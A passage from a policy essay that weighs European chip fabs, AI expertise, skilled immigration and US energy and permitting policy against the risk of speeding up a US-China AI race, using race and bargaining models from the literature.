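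Three months later, Intel canceled the largest of them. Germany had promised about €10 billion, a third of the cost, for two advanced fabs in Magdeburg. Intel had postponed the fabs in 2024 because it was losing money and had too few customers. Germany had not yet paid the subsidy, so it lost little cash, but it had planned around a single company for more than three years.

A less ambitious fab in Dresden has gone better. TSMC and three European partners started building it in 2024, with German aid covering about half of the €10 billion cost. It will make older types of chips for cars and industrial machines, and those chips will have customers even if AI stalls. That is still a lot of public money, so the fab is better described as expensive insurance than as a no-regret move.

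CFG estimates that reaching the 20 percent target would cost more than €250 billion and still leave Europe dependent on others for packaging, designs or raw materials. It would rather protect the European products that the rest of the industry already needs, such as ASML's machines, Zeiss's optics and TRUMPF's lasers. If another country cut off Europe's chip supply, the EU could respond in steps, for example by limiting software updates for machines that European companies have already sold.

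A 2025 dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, shows how hard it can be to use such power. The Dutch government took control of key decisions at the company, and China responded by blocking exports of the chips that Nexperia packages in China. The chips were simple and cheap, but carmakers soon warned that they would have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order within weeks. ASML is much harder to replace than Nexperia, but it also relies on foreign suppliers, including an American factory that makes its light sources.

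The dispute supports the most modest part of CFG's proposal, mapping who depends on whom. The map costs little and would be useful in any supply crisis, including one unrelated to AI. Research at firms like ASML is also valuable in most futures. Threatening to withhold their products is a gamble, and only the few countries that have such companies can do it.

### Hiring experts and attracting researchers

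*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) begins its case for preparation with Europe's strategic position in AI. CFG draws on that work to argue that European governments don't know enough about the progress of leading models. It recommends paying experts nearly what industry does, bypassing recruitment procedures that take many months, and giving them real authority. The EU's AI Office has mostly had to settle for junior staff because of low pay and slow hiring.

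As a cautionary example, CFG cites a Dutch advisory council that spent three and a half years on a 500-page report about AI without mentioning large language models. CFG says the report came out three weeks before ChatGPT, but its own footnote dates the report to November 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The earlier date makes the omission a little more excusable than CFG suggests, but the example still shows how quickly slow advice can go out of date.

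Small countries can reduce the cost by sharing testers. That may also get them better access, since an AI company is more likely to show an unreleased model to one European office than to 27 national ones. Each government still needs a few experts of its own to understand the results and apply them to its hospitals, schools and power grid.

Several governments are also trying to attract researchers who want to leave the United States. The EU set aside €500 million for 2025 to 2027 under its Choose Europe program. Britain created a £54 million fund for 60 to 80 researchers, or roughly £700,000 to £900,000 each. Canada announced a C$1.7 billion program in late 2025 to bring in more than 1,000 researchers. These programs cover many fields besides AI. It is too early to judge their results, and some of the researchers they fund would have moved anyway.

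AI researchers may be especially hard to attract with grants alone. European funders offer some leading scientists who move to the EU up to €2 million extra, which is less than one rack of the best AI servers costs. Recruitment therefore works better if the country also offers compute.

Visas are much cheaper than grants. In 2023, Canada offered work permits to 10,000 people who held American H-1B visas, and applications reached the limit within two days. Not all of the applicants will have moved, but the offer cost taxpayers almost nothing. Glennon found that American companies moved jobs to Canada when they could not get visas for foreign workers, which suggests that some employers would follow the workers there.

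### Which candidates travel well

Skilled immigration may be an even better policy outside the United States, because American restrictions have made more people willing to consider other countries. CFG's list is weaker for omitting it. Building technical expertise also makes sense in countries without leading AI companies, if small countries share the expensive testing. Faster permits and better grids are worthwhile there too, as long as factories and households would also use the new power lines.

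A country without a leading model would use high-security data centers to protect military plans, health records and specialized models rather than a lead in AI. CFG recommends SL3 or SL4 rather than SL5, and suggests that France and Germany build their own sites while smaller countries share. A modest shared site is low-regret. CFG also hopes that Europe could host inspections of American and Chinese models, but both powers would have to accept Europe as neutral, and China may not.

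Advanced fabs and very large public data centers depend most on a country being the AI leader. Operators in the United States are likely to get orders from Nvidia, OpenAI and other companies nearby, while Europe has to attract customers from abroad or buy the output itself. Issuing a few hundred work permits and hiring ten good testers is a much safer start for a country with a small budget.

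## Do these policies speed up a race between the United States and China?

American policy might affect how fast AI advances, while a data center in Denmark hardly does. If Chinese leaders see new American power plants, chip factories and visas as a bid for dominance, they may hurry their own AI projects, and American companies may then take more risks to stay ahead. A policy can therefore be worthwhile in every future and still do harm by making a worse future more likely. For most domestic policies this danger looks small, because they also benefit people outside AI and because private companies would race anyway. The danger is greater for policies that help only AI developers, take effect quickly and come with talk of beating China.

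### Security for one side, danger for the other

A country that arms only to protect itself can still make its neighbors less safe, and they may arm in response. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Robert Jervis used it to explain how countries with compatible goals can end up competing and even going to war. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that the problem is milder when defense has the advantage over attack, and when countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

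AI does badly on the second condition. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often identical. A satellite photograph can show a data center's cooling units, but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a model to break into Chinese networks. A power line between two cities is much less alarming because its civilian use is obvious.

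### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition affects safety. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

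A safe success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity" toward the winner, so at full enmity a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Cutting safety a little makes a team more likely to win, but also makes its victory more likely to end in disaster. Each team cuts until the two effects balance. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they balance at:

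safety level = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

The safety level cannot exceed 1. Adding teams lowers it because each team then expects to win less often and so has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, but it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy chooses a safety level of 0.3, so it has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

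| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowledge of the teams' capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous, because teams that know they are close have a strong reason to cut corners. The exception is the last row, where enmity is low and capability matters little. In that case, weak teams that know only their own capability take more risks than teams that know everyone's. Adding teams can make the race safer if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then more likely to be strong enough not to need to cut corners.

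The model assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck, so that the weaker country sometimes wins. Countries then compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. On balance, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if small leads nearly always decide the race. Not knowing a rival's progress can also start a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

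It is also unclear whether a larger lead is safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, it is safer if every team knows where the others stand. But in a model by Stafford and colleagues, as described by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a larger gap raises the risk between bitter rivals and lowers it between milder ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyzes a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries in exchange for its rival giving up the dangerous technology. When the rewards of winning are high, such a pact works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

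### Could both sides choose to hold back?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. A newsletter from RAND reports that the race to AGI could take this form. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show that it need not. In their model, two countries each choose to pause or to race toward superintelligence, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. There are four possible results:

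- Both pause, because each fears catastrophe more than it wants to win.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would pause if they trusted each other, but either will race if it expects the other to.
- The leader pauses, while the country behind races in the hope of overtaking it.

The first result becomes more likely as the feared harm from losing control grows, and a smaller advantage for the winner also makes a pause easier. The 15 percent figure is an assumption based on expert surveys, so the model is better at showing the direction of each factor's effect than at predicting what Washington or Beijing will do.

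Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any time, and think their results might extend to the United States and China. In their model, a disaster becomes possible once AI capability gets ahead of safety research. Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year if both companies race, and safety research advances half as fast as capability could. If the yearly chance of disaster is constant and above about 5 percent, both companies do better by staying level with safety research than by racing.

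The threshold is high partly because the companies in the model count only their own lost profits, not the harm to everyone else. Even above the threshold, both may race because each expects the other to. Restraint is also harder if companies can hide their best models, since a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' warning about knowledge, because the teams in their model choose once, while these companies can watch each other and react.

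In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 172 pairs of people played a race in which an unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more, but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often players chose the unsafe move. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had.

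The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Race position had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two fullest models, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Governments also make decisions differently from volunteers in a game. Still, the result on copying an opponent is consistent with the worry that one country's haste encourages the other's.

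### What a deal has to beat

Fighting harms both sides, so two countries should be able to agree on roughly the result they expect from it and avoid the harm. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asks why they sometimes fail to, and the same reasoning applies to an AI race. Suppose the advantages at stake are worth 100, the United States would win a race with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 20 from racing through spending, accidents and danger. Racing is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to the United States and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to China. Any deal that gives the United States between 40 and 80, and China the rest, is better for both than racing.

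| Situation | Least the US would accept | Most China would let the US have | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| US chance of winning rises to 0.7 | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| US cost of racing falls to 10 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Both sides' cost of racing rises to 30 | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Prize shrinks to 50 | 10 | 50 | 40, or four-fifths of the prize |

A stronger American position therefore shifts the terms of a deal in America's favor without narrowing the range of deals both countries would accept. Making the race cheaper or safer for the United States narrows that range, because the United States then has less to gain by avoiding a race.

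The room for a deal matters because neither side knows the true odds. Suppose American officials put the United States' chance of winning at 0.75 and Chinese officials put that same chance at 0.4. At the original costs, the United States would insist on at least 55 and China would concede up to 60, so they could still narrowly agree. If racing cost the United States only 10, it would insist on at least 65 and there would be no deal.

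The example also shows that better defenses can encourage or discourage racing. If they reduce the damage a country suffers from its own AI accidents, racing becomes less dangerous and there is less room for a deal. If they limit what the winner could do to the loser, winning is worth less and both sides have less reason to race. Defenses against hackers and engineered diseases do both to some extent, so their effect on a deal is uncertain, although they save lives either way.

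### Keeping a deal while power shifts

A deal that both sides prefer can still fail if one of them will soon be strong enough to break it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war in this way even when neither side is hiding anything.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 a year for ten years, and a race now would decide who gets all of it. China has a 40 percent chance of winning and would spend 200 on the race, so racing now is worth 0.4 × 1,000 − 200 = 200 to China. If China waits a year, the American chance of winning rises to 90 percent, and racing would have a negative value for China. The United States could then keep the entire prize for the remaining nine years. So even if the United States gave China the full 100 in the first year, China would gain more by racing immediately.

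Both countries would gain if China received 30 a year throughout, but China has no reason to believe that the United States would keep providing it. If the American chance of winning rose only to 65 percent, a later race would still be worth 115 to China, so the United States would have to offer at least 115 at that point. A generous offer in the first year could then make waiting worthwhile for China.

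Slow changes are therefore less dangerous than sudden ones. A transmission line that takes a decade to build gives China plenty of time to adjust, while a breakthrough in automated research might not. Verification can help by showing each side that the other is not secretly preparing such a breakthrough, though it can't stop a country from openly leaving an agreement.

### Four views of an American lead

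Marsh thinks the United States would probably use advanced AI better than China would, and that a larger lead could let it spend more on safety. A lead also worsens China's prospects without a deal, which might persuade a reluctant Beijing to negotiate. But if both governments already want a deal, making the race safer for the United States could leave too little room for one. Marsh therefore can't tell whether policies that strengthen the American position help or harm overall. The bargaining example supports that caution, because most such policies both improve the United States' odds in the race and make the race safer for it.

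Fist and colleagues are more confident that a lead is useful. They think the United States could extend its lead from about 8 months to more than two years, which would give it leverage and more time for safety work. They also argue that blocking data centers at home would weaken the United States in talks with China. But they concede that even a two-year lead would be fragile, and they see the lead as preparation for cooperation, so their position is closer to Marsh's than the two lists of recommendations suggest.

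Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, worry that countries will race recklessly if they expect whoever reaches AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that coming second would not be a catastrophe. They favor this over either sprinting or slowing down. In the bargaining example, this amounts to shrinking the prize. However, a rival may see weapons that counter its own as another threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly recommends restraint, reassurance and resilience over a proposal that great powers threaten to attack each other's AI projects.

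Another view is that public policy matters little compared with private investment. Sullivan and Feldman, in the essay republished by Kritik Bakis, call private companies the engine of the race and note that some would like to build their largest data centers abroad for cheaper energy and looser rules. A rough calculation supports this view. It assumes that the whole 8-month American lead comes from the tenfold advantage in compute, and that each further tenfold increase would add another 8 months. Domestic policies that raised American compute by 20 percent would then lengthen the lead by less than three weeks.

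Government can still have a larger effect by changing what companies and investors expect. Sullivan and Feldman argue that when officials call AI leadership a national priority, companies expect favorable rules and investors take bigger risks, perhaps more than they would after a slow appropriation from Congress. If so, giving a speech about winning the race could speed it up more than building a new power line.

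In the essays collected by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage also disagree about speed. Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which neither country knows how close the other is, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Brundage replies that companies are already cutting corners to keep up, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Brundage's argument is stronger when applied to the present race. Kreps's argument depends on openness, and although the race is fast, leading companies keep their best models private for months.

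### How has Beijing reacted?

There is little evidence that American construction has changed what China builds. According to Fist and colleagues, China generated about as much electricity as the United States in 2010 and more than twice as much in 2025, when it added over 430 gigawatts of wind and solar. Most of that growth came before anyone was building power plants for AI, so it can't have been a response to American data centers.

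In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centers. Within days, the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in financing for the AI industry over five years. The timing suggests a link, though Stargate may have affected the publicity for the bank's program more than the program itself, since a large bank can hardly prepare one in a few days.

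That July, the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Three days later, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI. He was opening a conference scheduled long before, so his speech isn't clear evidence of a reaction either. In August, the Chinese government set out a program called AI Plus, which emphasizes using AI throughout the economy. That fits the view, which Sullivan and Feldman take seriously, that China may care more about adoption than about reaching superintelligence first, though it could be pursuing both.

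Unlike a shorter permit process in Ohio, export controls directly deny China something it wants to buy. Marsh argues that chip controls encourage smuggling and give China a stronger reason to develop its own chip industry. Chinese anger at export controls is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to faster permitting.

The two governments are also talking. Fist and colleagues saw the AI risk dialogue planned for September 2026 as a chance to develop shared guidelines for automated AI research and discuss how each side could check the other. As Stan reported, the two countries have agreed on a dialogue about superintelligence and a channel for dealing with incidents, but not on limits to development. Narrow agreements have some precedent. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and companies from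 both countries signed voluntary AI safety commitments in Seoul that year.

So a huge American construction boom has not prevented talks. Without it, the talks might have gone further, or China might have had less reason to take part.

### Power and permits

General grid expansion has little effect on the race. Most lines take years to build, serve many users and look like ordinary infrastructure. Cheaper electricity also does little to lower the cost of racing. In the earlier example of a 100-megawatt data center, a 10 percent cut in electricity prices would lower the combined yearly cost of power and equipment by less than 1 percent.

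Getting power sooner affects the race more than getting it more cheaply. The Duke researchers estimated that the existing grid could take 76 gigawatts of new demand if large users cut back briefly at peak times. If data centers took all of it and had enough chips to use it, American data-center capacity would more than double. By the same rough calculation as before, that would add about three months to the American lead. This kind of flexible demand is one of the best energy policies on cost, but it could also affect the race the most. A shortage of chips or money would reduce that effect.

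A power plant that serves only one AI campus is harder to defend as ordinary infrastructure, because it mostly speeds up AI development.

The same distinction applies to permits. A law that helps railways, factories and wind farms gives Beijing little reason for alarm, and the 2026 permitting law will take years to have much effect. A fast track for large data centers on federal land takes effect sooner and mainly helps the companies that are racing. But refusing permits might only partly slow those companies, since some would build in other countries, where American regulators have less control over safety.

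### Chips and people

A subsidized chip factory in Arizona may not increase the number of AI chips that American companies can buy. If TSMC would otherwise have built the same capacity in Taiwan, the subsidy changes where the chips are made, and Nvidia's customers get about as many as they would have otherwise. In that case, the subsidy has little effect on an AI race in peacetime.

The effect on a crisis over Taiwan could be larger. Losing Taiwanese production would do the United States less harm if it had fabs at home, just as racing does it less harm in the third row of the bargaining table. American leaders might therefore concede less to avoid a confrontation. Chinese leaders might also conclude that they should act before the new fabs open, which is Powell's problem of a shift in power. Both effects are weak while Arizona remains years behind Taiwan and lacks packaging plants. Subsidies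 for the mature chips used in cars and hospitals affect an AI race less than subsidies for the most advanced processors, though they also make a long crisis easier to endure.

Immigration affects both countries' chances at once, because a researcher who moves from Beijing to California strengthens the United States and weakens China. The shift is gradual, so it shouldn't create a sudden reason to race. Restricting immigration would slow AI overall less than it would slow AI in the United States, because many of those researchers would work elsewhere, some of them in China, as happened during the China Initiative.

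China is competing for the same people. In October 2025, it opened a new visa for young scientists and engineers. It had announced the visa in August, before Trump's $100,000 fee on H-1B petitions, so the visa was not a response to the fee.

Admitting skilled people in many fields has little to do with an AI race. A program that recruits only leading AI researchers would affect the race more, especially if officials promoted it as a way to weaken China. Admitting founders could also increase the number of competing teams, which raises the danger in most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But few start-ups can afford to train a frontier model, so most new founders would not join the race.

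### What experts tell each side

Government expertise could make a deal easier to reach. If testers in both countries found that racing was more dangerous than their leaders had believed, the loss each side expects from racing in the bargaining example might rise from 20 to 30, and the room for a deal would grow from 40 to 60. If only American officials learned this, the room would still grow to 50. Good tests could also show that a feared danger is small, which would shrink the room for a deal, but officials should know that too.

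Information about the rival is riskier. Fist and colleagues want American intelligence agencies to follow Chinese AI companies closely. If the agencies found that China was far behind, officials could be more cautious, but if they found that it was weeks behind, American companies might skip tests to stay ahead. Having no information is also risky, because officials may assume the worst and race against a Chinese project that hardly exists. Information is safest when both governments can check it and have a way to slow down together.

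The office's purpose also matters. Testers who publish what they learn about safety give China useful knowledge without threatening it. A secret team that looks for ways to use AI against Chinese networks may be necessary for defense, but it belongs in a military budget, and the decision to fund it should account for the reaction it might provoke.

### The cost of calling it a race

Officials often describe ordinary policies as part of a race. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. It warns that the same reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling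 behind.

Talk of a race can win votes for a power line or a visa reform that would otherwise fail, but it also makes safety rules harder to pass and gives Chinese leaders reason to expect a sprint. In the essays collected by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right, and James Fearon argues that AGI probably won't let any country escape nuclear retaliation. If Fearon is right, winning is worth less than many officials assume, and exaggerating its value needlessly makes a deal harder to reach.

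Chinese analysts will look at what the United States builds as well as what its officials say, so describing an AI-only power plant differently won't make it look harmless. Different language can help with policies that also serve purposes other than AI. Washington can defend a transmission line by what it does for household bills, and an immigration reform by the doctors and engineers it admits. If such a policy can't pass without a promise to beat China, its supporters should count the effect of that promise among the policy's drawbacks.
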